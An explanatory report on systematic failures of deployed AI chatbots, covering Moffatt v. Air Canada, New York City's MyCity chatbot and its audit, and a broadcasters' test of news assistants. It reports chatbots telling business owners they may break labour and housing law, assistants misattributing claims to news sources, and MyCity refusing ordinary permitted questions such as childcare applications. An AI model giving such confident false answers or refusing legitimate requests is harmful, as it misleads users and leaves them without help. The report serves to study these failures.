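# Systematic failures in deployed generative AI: misleading chatbot answers, omissions in summaries and insecure code

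## What makes a failure systematic

A systematic failure is one that recurs for an identifiable kind of input, task or output, so that anyone who knows the pattern can predict it. The products discussed here contain large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of text. Some are chatbots that answer the public's questions and keep getting the same sort of question wrong. Others summarise documents or conversations and keep omitting the same sort of fact, or write computer code that repeatedly has the same security flaw. These failures happen in ordinary use, without anyone trying to trick the system.

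### The parts of a deployed application

People usually encounter a model as one component of a larger product, the deployed application. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot how to close an account. The application adds the bank's standing instructions on tone and on topics to avoid. It also searches the bank's documents and adds the passages it finds to the question, a step called retrieval. The model receives all this as one long text and writes a reply. A filter may then block or alter the reply, and the interface displays the result, perhaps with links and a disclaimer.

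An error can enter at any of these points. The model may have learned something false. The bank may instruct the model to answer briefly, so the model leaves out the exception that mattered to this customer. Retrieval may fetch last year's fee schedule, which the model then repeats accurately. A filter may remove a correct warning, or the interface may put the link to the real policy where few people look. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts fifteen such faults by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in its inputs or in the surrounding tools and operations. Several of them give no signal. For instance, when a conversation exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, the oldest part drops out, along with any instructions in it, and the next reply looks as fluent as the last.

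*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) gives some evidence of where engineers find faults. It classifies 150 incidents in working systems that combine models with other software. Retrieval accounted for 25.3% of them, text generation for 20.7%, and calls to outside tools for 19.3%. Stale search indexes alone accounted for 10.7%. The categories overlap, since a model that receives incoherent passages tends to invent a coherent answer from them. The incidents also include slowdowns and an endless retry loop that ran up $2,400 in charges over a weekend. The percentages cover only recorded incidents, so they probably leave out polite but wrong answers that no customer disputes.

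### Hallucination, omission and the naive prompt

A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source or the facts do not support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three popular chatbots, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles and years, all wrong.

An omission is information the reader needs that is in the source but missing from the output. For example, a hospital letter records a penicillin allergy, and a summary for the next doctor correctly describes the operation and current medication but leaves out the allergy. Checking each line of the summary against the letter can catch hallucinations but not this omission, because every sentence in the summary is true. The checker has to start from the letter and decide which of its facts the next doctor needs. In *Do It Right! A Methodology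 for Successful NLP System Development*, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) warn researchers who extract data from medical records about both kinds of error. They add that differently worded prompts with the same meaning can produce different results.

Problems with generated code often begin with a naive prompt, an ordinary request that says what the user wants without mentioning security or other safeguards, such as "write a page where customers log in with an email address and a password". The resulting page may log customers in correctly but store their passwords in readable form.

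### Random and systematic failure

Engineers distinguished random from systematic failures long before language models existed. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can remove. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, Lundteigen and Rausand contrast this with a random hardware failure, which happens at an unpredictable time as a component degrades. A worn bearing is a random failure, whereas a mistake in a machine's drawing is systematic because every machine made from that drawing has it.

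Software does not wear out, so on this scheme an ordinary bug is systematic. Language models are harder to classify because most applications pick each next word partly by chance, and the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. A definition from the science of measurement is more useful here. The JCGM, an international committee on measurement, defines systematic error as the component that in repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner", and its cause may be unknown. By the same test, an AI product's failure is systematic if it is predictable. Testers can establish that a chatbot fails on a certain kind of question long before anyone finds out why. A failure is random if no one can identify a connection between it and the kind of request.

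An overall error rate hides the difference. Divide everything that people ask of a product into classes, and let class $i$ have share $w_i$ of use and failure rate $q_i$. The overall error rate is then

$$E = \sum_i w_i q_i .$$

Two invented systems both have an error rate $E$ of 5%. The even system fails on 5% of requests in every class. The concentrated system always fails on one class, which makes up 5% of use, and never fails elsewhere. The systems differ when users try again. If the tries are independent within a class, the probability that three in a row all fail is $\sum_i w_i q_i^3$. This is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, for the even system and 0.05 × 1³, which is still 5%, for the concentrated one. If a million people each asked one question three times, 125 would get no right answer from the even system, compared with 50,000 from the concentrated one. Any other way of spreading a 5% error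 rate over the classes gives a figure between these two.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same complaint about accuracy scores for AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. They point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. Their examples of failure in use include New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners. Among other measures, they propose outcome consistency, the average over tasks of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate on a task. It equals 1 when the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task.

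In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into bias, the tendency towards one particular wrong result, and variance, the scatter between tries. For code, they score each test as passed or failed and take the squared distance from a perfect score. For the even system, this gives a squared bias of 0.05², or 0.0025, and a variance of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Variance therefore accounts for 95% of the error in the even system and none of it in the concentrated system.

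| | Even system | Concentrated system |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Three independent tries all fail | 0.0125% | 5% |
| At least two of three tries fail | 0.725% | 5% |
| Outcome consistency (Rabanser and colleagues) | 0.81 | 1 |
| Share of error due to variance (Hägele and colleagues) | 95% | 0% |

The concentrated system gets a perfect consistency score, but it fails 100% of the time for people whose questions all belong to the bad class. Its maker is still better placed than the maker of the even system if someone has found that class, because staff can take over those requests or engineers can repair the cause. The even system has no such class to target. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That preference seems right only once the maker knows which failures to expect.

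### Signs of a pattern

The easiest way to check whether a failure is systematic is to ask the same question again. Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 answers to each question before they separated bias from variance. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times on each of 15 models. They switched off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it, but agents that had solved a task still often failed it on another run. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. Even if a model fails a question thirty times out of thirty, testers need to try rewordings and related questions before they can conclude that it fails on a whole class of questions.

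Failures may also be concentrated in one class and rare in the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions from ten areas of law. Mean accuracy ranged from 81% in labour law to 71% in procedural and administrative law, a modest gap given that some areas had only twenty-odd questions. Failures followed the form of the correct answer more clearly. When it was "both" or "none of the above", the models tended to choose a concrete, plausible option instead, and two of the five questions that all 15 models missed were of this type. But a cluster of failures can also come from the test itself. Of the other three questions that every model missed, one required a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars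 dispute. Fourteen models also missed a question with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

A third sign of a systematic failure is that the errors often go in the same direction rather than scattering at random. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. Two other companies' chatbots also gave answers that were too high. If a chatbot that advises people on benefits erred in one direction like this, the same people would lose out each time, because no errors in the opposite direction would balance theirs.

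The same failure may also appear in products from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong. The two models often gave the same wrong answer, especially when both were more accurate models. One pair agreed on 99.87% of such questions although their makers had disclosed no direct relationship, which may reflect a shared misconception or an undisclosed shared origin. In the Colombian test, models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When Manrique and colleagues had all 15 models vote, the majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of them. A second opinion from another chatbot is therefore less useful than it appears if the two tend to make the same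 mistakes. However, both studies tested models rather than finished products, and a failure can be systematic in just one product if, for example, it is caused by an outdated page in that company's document collection.

Some failures are systematic even though the individual wrong answers look random. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if the model knew it. Three tries produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. One could have predicted that the model would answer wrongly, though not which dates it would give. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model can learn it only from mentions in its training text, and a date that appears there once is hard to tell from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues derive a rough lower limit on hallucination from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text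 appear exactly once, a model should, after the first stage of training, hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Later training can teach a model to reply that it does not know, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for that reply, so guessing has a higher expected score.

The arithmetic used for the two invented systems also applies to this mixed case. Suppose one class of questions makes up 10% of use and fails half the time, and nothing else fails. The overall failure rate is again 5%, and the probability that three tries all fail is 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25%. Asking again helps, but three failures in a row are still a hundred times as likely as in the even system. A tester who noticed only that the answers kept changing might attribute the failures to chance and never look for what the unstable questions have in common.

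### One wrong answer: Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's mistake concerns a single reply. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked at full price, applied within days and did not get the refund. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

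Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

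One misleading reply and one customer who reasonably relied on it were enough for liability, but they do not establish a systematic failure. Moffatt's evidence of what the chatbot had written was a screenshot, and the decision contains no record of other customers' conversations or of anyone asking the question again. It is also uncertain whether a language model wrote the reply. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan suggested in *A Word of Caution* that it may have sent pre-scripted replies triggered by keywords. A spokesperson quoted in National Magazine, a Canadian legal magazine, said that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI "became available". That seems to conflict with an Ars Technica report, reproduced on downes.ca, that the airline's chief information officer had earlier described the chatbot as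 an AI "experiment".

Whether the chatbot's error was systematic depends partly on the technology behind it. A scripted chatbot would have sent the same wrong paragraph to everyone whose question contained the right keywords, but a language model might have produced that sentence once and the correct rule the next ten times. The screenshot is compatible with both. To tell them apart, someone would have had to ask the chatbot the bereavement question many times in different words, then ask about the airline's other refund rules. When Ars Technica visited the website after the ruling, the chatbot appeared to have been removed.

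## New York City's chatbot for business owners

Journalists, lawyers and city auditors questioned New York City's MyCity chatbot repeatedly between early 2024 and late 2025 and published many of its replies, so there is far more evidence about it than the single reply in Moffatt's screenshot. The agency that ran the chatbot also measured its accuracy, but the auditors disputed the result.

The chatbot advised people who ran a business in the city or wanted to start one. In its October 2023 announcement, the NYC Mayor's Office (2023) promised them easier access to "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The journalist Jule Pattison-Gordon reported that an in-house team led the work with outside partners and used a Microsoft interface on top of OpenAI's technology. According to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic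 Tools* (2026), the chatbot had been in use since September 2023 and later ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, explained in an interview that Nieman Lab republished that such chatbots generally rely on retrieval. The model should therefore have answered from the city's own pages.

Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case on a panel in March 2024 and told the audience, "That can't happen to government." The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes the remark from a recording.

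### Tests by journalists in 2024

On 29 March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, published *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) jointly with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. Reporters had asked the chatbot questions that a landlord, restaurant owner or employer might ask. One question was about Section 8 vouchers, a housing subsidy for low-income tenants. Landlords in the city may not reject tenants for paying with a voucher, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot replied that landlords did not have to accept the vouchers.

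The chatbot had also given one Markup reporter the correct answer. According to a republished version of the article, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI* (2026), ten Markup staff members then each asked the same question, and all ten got the wrong answer. Ten wrong answers in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if the chatbot were wrong half the time, and 1 in 20 if it were wrong 74% of the time. The failure rate on this question was therefore probably high, provided that the tries were independent and nobody changed the chatbot between them. After the story appeared, Quartz got the correct answer to a similar question, which could be because the chatbot's answers vary or because it had been quickly fixed.

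Other journalists then tested the chatbot themselves. For the Associated Press, Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, reported errors about dismissing staff and handling waste. The chatbot also said that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled, and recommended telling the customers. Shibu, in *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps Getting Facts Wrong*, described a retest for Entrepreneur magazine a week after the first article. The chatbot now answered some of The Markup's questions correctly but still got the rules on cash and the minimum wage wrong.

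| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept housing vouchers? | No | Yes, with a minor exception | The Markup |
| May an employer take a cut of tips? | Yes | No | The Markup, Quartz |
| May a business refuse cash? | Yes | No, since 2020 | The Markup, Shibu |
| May a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No | The Markup |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 from 2024 | Shibu |
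| Must a shop show the full price, including any card surcharge, before checkout? | No | Yes, since February 2024 | Shibu |
| May an employer fire a worker who complains of sexual harassment? | Yes | No | Offenhartz |
| Must businesses compost? | No | Yes | Offenhartz |

These errors probably had more than one cause. The minimum wage and the surcharge rule had both changed in the previous few months, so an out-of-date page or a model trained on older text could explain those two answers. A Reuters report in ThePrint gave the same wrong wage. But the cash law dated from 2020 and the ban on refusing tenants with rental assistance from 2008, long before the launch. The chatbot replied that the city had no regulations requiring businesses to accept cash. A model could easily produce that answer if retrieval had found no page on the subject, because nothing in its input would contradict it. This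 is a guess, since Microsoft declined to answer The Markup's questions about its role in building the chatbot. The wording of the questions probably doesn't fully explain the errors, as reporters found similar ones in other languages.

Every wrong answer in the table favours the business over its workers, tenants or customers, or spares it a duty. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the chatbot was biased towards telling owners what they wanted to hear. Reporters mostly asked about things the law forbids or requires, so a wrong answer would tell owners that they could do something forbidden or skip something required. To measure a bias, someone would also have had to ask about things that owners are free to do and count how often the chatbot wrongly said they were forbidden. The harm is easier to establish, because an owner who believed these answers could have broken the law and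 harmed workers or tenants. The Markup found no one who had definitely acted on a wrong answer, although the head of a restaurant trade group said that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies.

### How the answer about tips went wrong

In *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*, Wilkins quotes the chatbot's reply about tips, which said "yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips". The reply also gave a rule from the city's information on payroll and tip reporting: employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report all of them to their employer, who must report them in turn. From this the chatbot concluded that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips".

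The chatbot stated the reporting rule correctly, but the rule only requires workers to disclose how much they received. It does not determine who keeps the money. The chatbot's conclusion would follow only if an employer's right to know about a payment included a right to part of it. As Quartz pointed out, New York's Department of Labor prohibits employers from taking any part of an employee's tip.

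*New York Laws for Tipped Employees*, from the legal publisher Nolo, describes a real and related exception called the tip credit, which lets employers in some states count tips towards the wages they owe. If the minimum wage is $16 an hour and the credit is $5, the employer pays $11 and the server's tips make up the remaining $5. This lowers the employer's wage bill, but the server still keeps every dollar that customers leave. A restaurant owner asking about tips might well have wanted to know about this.

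Soma suspected that nobody had loaded the city's documents into the chatbot, because it got such basic questions wrong. His own demonstration chatbot had answered some of the same questions correctly from documents he uploaded. The tips answer suggests that the city's chatbot had at least some of the documents, because the reporting rule came from the city's information. More likely, retrieval fetched a page about tips and employers that did not settle the question, and the model supplied a conclusion anyway.

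The chatbot described its source accurately but hallucinated a conclusion that the source did not support. This sort of error is hard for a user to catch, because an owner who checked the cited page would have found the $20 rule there and might have taken the whole reply as confirmed.

### Identical questions and small changes of wording

City council members asked about progress later in 2024. Matthew Fraser, the city's technology commissioner, told a September hearing that his office collected data on the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). Alex Foard of the same office said at another hearing that model upgrades had reduced errors, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*. He had no figures with him and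 could not describe the testing before launch.

The New York City Comptroller, whose office audits city agencies, published figures on the chatbot in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System*, dated 30 December 2025. The audit covered the whole MyCity project, on which the city had spent more than $100 million. In March 2025, the Office of Technology and Innovation had already added material from 311, the city's general information service, so people could also ask the chatbot about topics such as parking, childcare and benefits.

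The auditors asked whether a restaurant could dispose of its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot apologised and replied that its knowledge was "currently limited to New York City government topics". When they asked the same question again, it gave a detailed answer. They also typed "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got no informative reply. When they moved "kid" to the end of the request, the chatbot answered in detail. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the outcome, but the auditors do not give the questions they used to test this.

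Agency officials told the auditors that generative AI does not always produce consistent information. The auditors added that the agency kept updating the underlying data, which could also make the responses vary. A small edit to a question might also change the response because of how such systems are usually designed. Retrieval software typically converts a question into a list of numbers and looks for passages with similar numbers. Changing capitals or word order can shift the numbers slightly and so lead the software to different passages. If the application also screens out questions that seem off topic, a trivial edit can determine whether it accepts a borderline question.

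However, the result with the trash question makes the summer-camp result harder to interpret. If the chatbot could switch from refusing to answering with no change in the wording, it might have done the same with the summer-camp request by chance. If it refused such requests half the time regardless of phrasing, a tester who tried two versions once each would see a refusal followed by an answer in a quarter of cases. To show that word order mattered, the auditors would have needed to test each version many times and compare the refusal rates, which they do not report doing.

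Whether wording or chance caused the refusals matters because it changes who might be affected. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language could fare worse. If the wording caused the refusals, someone who regularly writes phrases like "kid 5 year old" would be refused repeatedly, and asking again in the same style would help little. If chance caused them, everyone would face the same risk and a second try would often succeed. The auditors' examples make the first explanation plausible enough to test properly.

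The auditors also drew on the agency's own records. One weekly report analysed 48 user questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23 (48%). Five of the 23 were about childcare services. The unanswered questions included who the current mayor was and how to apply for childcare. The failure rate for all questions may be different, because the auditors do not explain how the agency chose these 48 and it may have picked difficult ones.

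### What the accuracy figures measured

The agency replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate from week to week and had almost no hallucinations, and that negative feedback came to about 2.25% of all responses. The auditors had calculated much worse figures from the same records, mostly because the two sides used different denominators.

To get its accuracy rate, the agency divided the number of accurate responses by a count that it called "User Prompts Recorded (Q&R)". The auditors divided by the number of questions asked and got rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. If $A$ is the number of accurate responses, $R$ the number of recorded prompts and $Q$ the number of questions asked, the two rates are related by

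$$\frac{A}{Q} = \frac{A}{R} \times \frac{R}{Q} .$$

In the August period with the lowest rate, $A/Q$ was 0.848. If $A/R$ was 0.95, $R/Q$ was about 0.89, so the agency left roughly 11% of the questions out of its denominator. A higher claimed accuracy would mean that it left out even more. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August, or about 250 a week. At these rates, about 212 of a week's 250 questions would get an accurate response, 11 would get an inaccurate one, and the agency's calculation would leave out the other 27.

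The agency's rate measures how often a recorded response was accurate, which is useful to engineers assessing the quality of the generated text. The auditors' rate measures how often a person who asked something got an accurate response, which is closer to the public's experience. It may understate the chatbot's performance, though, because some people send spam or ask about matters unrelated to the city, and the chatbot is correct to decline those. The best denominator would be the questions the chatbot should have answered. Neither side published a rate on that basis for a full week, and the sample of 48 is the nearest substitute.

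The auditors do not explain exactly which prompts were missing from the recorded count. If they were mostly refusals, the chatbot's measured accuracy could rise simply because it refused more of the difficult questions. The 23 unanswered questions would be about 9% of an average week's total, which is the right order of magnitude to account for much of the gap.

The auditors also criticised the accuracy figure because it excluded responses that the agency had labelled "Room for Improvement", and because the August report recorded no inconsistent responses, although they had easily found some. Elsewhere in the audit, they write that the July and August reports did list inconsistent or inaccurate responses among the problems to fix, so their account is not entirely clear. A weekly review of real conversations is a poor way to find inconsistency, because a reviewer who reads one answer to a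 question cannot tell whether the chatbot would answer it differently next time.

The agency's claim that almost none of the responses were hallucinations is also puzzling. It defined a hallucination as any false or fabricated response, including one that used content from outside the city's business and 311 material. If the claim is true and up to 5% of responses were inaccurate, most of the inaccurate ones must have been something other than false, perhaps incomplete or irrelevant. The agency gave no breakdown in its reply.

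The dispute over feedback is about the denominator. Users could click a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and 70 did so in the two months. Fifty of them, or 71%, clicked thumbs down. The agency's weekly reports had also calculated negative feedback as a share of the ratings, but its reply to the audit used all of the roughly 2,200 responses, which lowers the figure to about 2.3%.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | What it measures |
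|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Accurate responses | Prompts in the agency's recorded count | Quality of the recorded responses |
| 84.8% to 92.7% | Accurate responses | All questions asked | Chance that a question gets an accurate response |
| 48% | Unanswered questions | 48 questions the chatbot should have answered | Failure to answer within that sample |
| 71% | Negative ratings | 70 ratings | Opinion among people who rated |
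| About 2.25% | Negative ratings | All responses | How often a response led to a recorded complaint |

The agency's figure is not a valid measure of dissatisfaction. Only about 3.2% of questions led to a rating, so the figure could not have exceeded 3.2% even if every rating had been negative. Using it this way assumes that users were satisfied with the answers to the other 97% of questions.

The auditors' 71% is not a reliable estimate for all users either, because the people who rate an answer choose to do so, and annoyed people may be more likely to bother. Let $d$ be the true share of dissatisfied users and let $k$ be how many times likelier a dissatisfied user is to leave a rating than a satisfied one. With 50 negative ratings and 20 positive ones,

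$$\frac{d}{1-d} \times k = \frac{50}{20} .$$

If both groups are equally likely to rate, $k$ is 1 and $d$ is 71%. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate, $d$ falls to 33%, and at ten times it is 20%. Dissatisfied users would have to be about 109 times as likely to rate for $d$ to be as low as 2.25%. The true share was therefore probably below 71% and far above 2.25%, but the ratings are not enough to narrow it much further.

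Ratings are also an unreliable measure of accuracy, whatever the denominator, because an ordinary user had no way to tell whether a reply was false, as The Markup observed. An employer falsely told that taking workers' tips was legal might have clicked thumbs up, while someone who got a correct but unwelcome answer might have clicked thumbs down. Clear refusals probably attract complaints more reliably than confident mistakes do, so a maker that relies on ratings could easily overlook the mistakes, which are more dangerous.

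### The agency's defence

The Office of Technology and Innovation rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to conduct structured exercises to find flaws in the chatbot, known as red-teaming. In its reply, which the New York City Comptroller published with the audit, the agency said that it already did this. It said that it also reviewed responses every week for accuracy, relevance and bias, and adjusted the content when it found high-priority problems. It objected that the auditors relied on "isolated examples without proportional context" and argued that generative AI can always give different responses to the same question.

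The agency included a one-page summary of a 2023 test with its reply. The auditors judged the summary too vague to show whether the testers had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent responses, or how often they had tested. The test also predates the errors published in 2024 and the 311 material the agency added in 2025. The agency may have done more than it documented for the auditors.

The complaint about isolated examples is partly fair. The auditors published only a handful of their questions, and they acknowledge that their results cannot be used to estimate how the chatbot performs overall. But an overall error rate can hide errors concentrated in one kind of question, as the two invented systems showed. By the agency's own figure, up to 110 of the 2,200 questions asked in July and August could have received inaccurate answers, and those could have included every question from employers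 about tips.

The randomness of generative AI doesn't excuse very much either. It explains why the chatbot refused the trash question and then answered it, but not why ten people in a row got the same wrong answer about vouchers.

### Warnings, refusals and removal

The city first responded to the 2024 reports by strengthening the warning on the chatbot's page. The page had always carried a small note that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". Within days of The Markup's first article, it described the chatbot more prominently as a beta product, one still under trial, and advised visitors to check answers against the links provided and not to use them as legal or professional advice. Adams defended keeping the chatbot online and said the city would fix the problems. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to the early days of the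 map service MapQuest.

The warning corrected none of the answers. Users were supposed to check the chatbot's links, but The Markup had found that these were often missing. The warning also conflicted with the chatbot's advertised purpose, which included helping owners comply with regulations and avoid fines. The chatbot was supposed to save them the work of looking up rules, but anyone who heeded the warning would still have had to look them up elsewhere. On 2 April 2024 a reporter asked whether the chatbot was suitable for professional business advice, and it replied that it was.

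Restricting the chatbot's topics had more effect. Later in 2024, The Markup noted in the introduction to its interview with Soma that the chatbot seemed to answer fewer questions. A refusal is clearly better than a false "yes", because an employer who gets no answer about tips still has a reason to look up the law.

But by 2025 the chatbot was also refusing questions about trash collection schedules, business licences and cash assistance. It replied that it could discuss only New York City government topics, although these all qualify. A parent who asked how to apply for childcare, a harmless question, got no answer and might have concluded that the city offered no such help. The restrictions may not have caused all of these refusals, since the agency was expanding the chatbot's material in the same period and faulty retrieval could produce the same message.

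It is also unclear how many of the original errors the city corrected and how many it suppressed. The auditors retested questions from the press reports but published no separate results for them, so by late 2025 the chatbot might have answered the tips question correctly, refused to answer it or still got it wrong. Other cities had avoided much of this problem by offering more limited chatbots. Offenhartz reported that Los Angeles closely curated the content of its chatbots, which did not use large language models.

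The city closed the chatbot as part of a search for savings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible cut. By 4 February the city had taken it offline and replaced it with a notice that the beta test had ended.

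In October 2026 Mamdani's administration proposed a rule for businesses that use automated customer service (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Businesses would have to disclose that they use such a system, let customers speak to a person instead, and keep the system from repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information.

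## General assistants answering questions about news and voting

The MyCity chatbot only had to explain one city's rules, using about 2,000 web pages. General assistants such as ChatGPT take questions about anything and often search the web for answers, so nobody can check all their sources in advance. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used these assistants to follow the news, up from 7% the year before.

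### The broadcasters' test

In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from four assistants: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated the work and the BBC led it. They published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

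The organisers started from questions that audiences had typed into search engines and kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered. They did not look for hard questions or try to trick the assistants. The list included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Every broadcaster asked these 30 questions, translated where necessary, which produced 2,709 graded answers. Some broadcasters also asked about local affairs, which produced another 353.

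The testers used the free versions with default settings, as most people would, and opened a new conversation for each question. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when the free ChatGPT ran on the GPT-4o model and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash.

The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants treated their journalism. Many broadcasters also lifted, for the test, the blocks that normally stop AI companies' software from reading their websites. Without that access, an assistant has to rely on other sources. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a study of 100 news queries from late 2025 in which neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC.

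The journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer. They graded it on five criteria:

- whether its facts and quotations were accurate
- whether its sources supported its claims
- whether it separated opinion from fact
- whether it added a slant that readers might attribute to the broadcaster
- whether it gave a non-expert enough context

An answer could have no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. For accuracy, "significant" meant errors that could materially mislead the reader.

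### What the headline rate includes

By this standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%, which included both wrong facts and wrong quotations. The table shows results for each assistant, and its column on facts excludes quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
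|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |

Gemini raises the overall rate of significant issues considerably. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant issue and 18% had a significant sourcing problem. Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, but 20% of its answers that contained quotations got them seriously wrong. When quotation errors are included, all four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

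Gemini had two main sourcing problems. In 42% of its answers, it gave no link to a specific page, and this counted as a significant issue in the study even if everything in the answer was true. In 54%, it used phrases like "according to Radio France" but linked to a different organisation or gave no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

The EBU and BBC suspect that the opening request to use a broadcaster's sources caused some of the false credits, because Gemini said it was using those sources when it wasn't. If so, people who ask a plain question would see false credits less often. The organisers could have checked by asking some questions with and without the request. The test is less likely to have caused the missing links, since a request for sources should, if anything, encourage links.

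The 20% figure is therefore the better measure of how often an assistant will give false information. The 45% figure matters more to readers who intend to check the answer, because an answer with no usable source is hard to check. Journalists reported that reviewing a single answer could take several hours.

### Questions that produced the most errors

The EBU and the BBC call the problems "systemic" because they appeared across every language, assistant and broadcaster. This shows that the problems are widespread. Excluding sourcing problems, their frequency also differed between questions, which is better evidence that they are predictable. Each question below received about 90 answers.

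| Question | Answers with a significant issue other than sourcing |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Why did the US bomb Yemen? | 46% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

The organisers think assistants struggle when facts change quickly, when a story has a complicated timeline, or when an answer has to distinguish claims from facts. They formed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new questions, but it fits the individual errors well.

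In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's two-sentence answer even included the date of Francis's death. The model had probably learned from years of text that Francis was pope, then copied the date from a web page without revising what it had learned. Old sources can also lead to outdated answers. Relying on a 2006 BBC article, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

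When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Gemini whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator, Gemini wrongly listed SVT among the critics who argued that he had undermined democratic institutions. SVT had only reported what the critics said. Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but answered that, according to the website, he had not.

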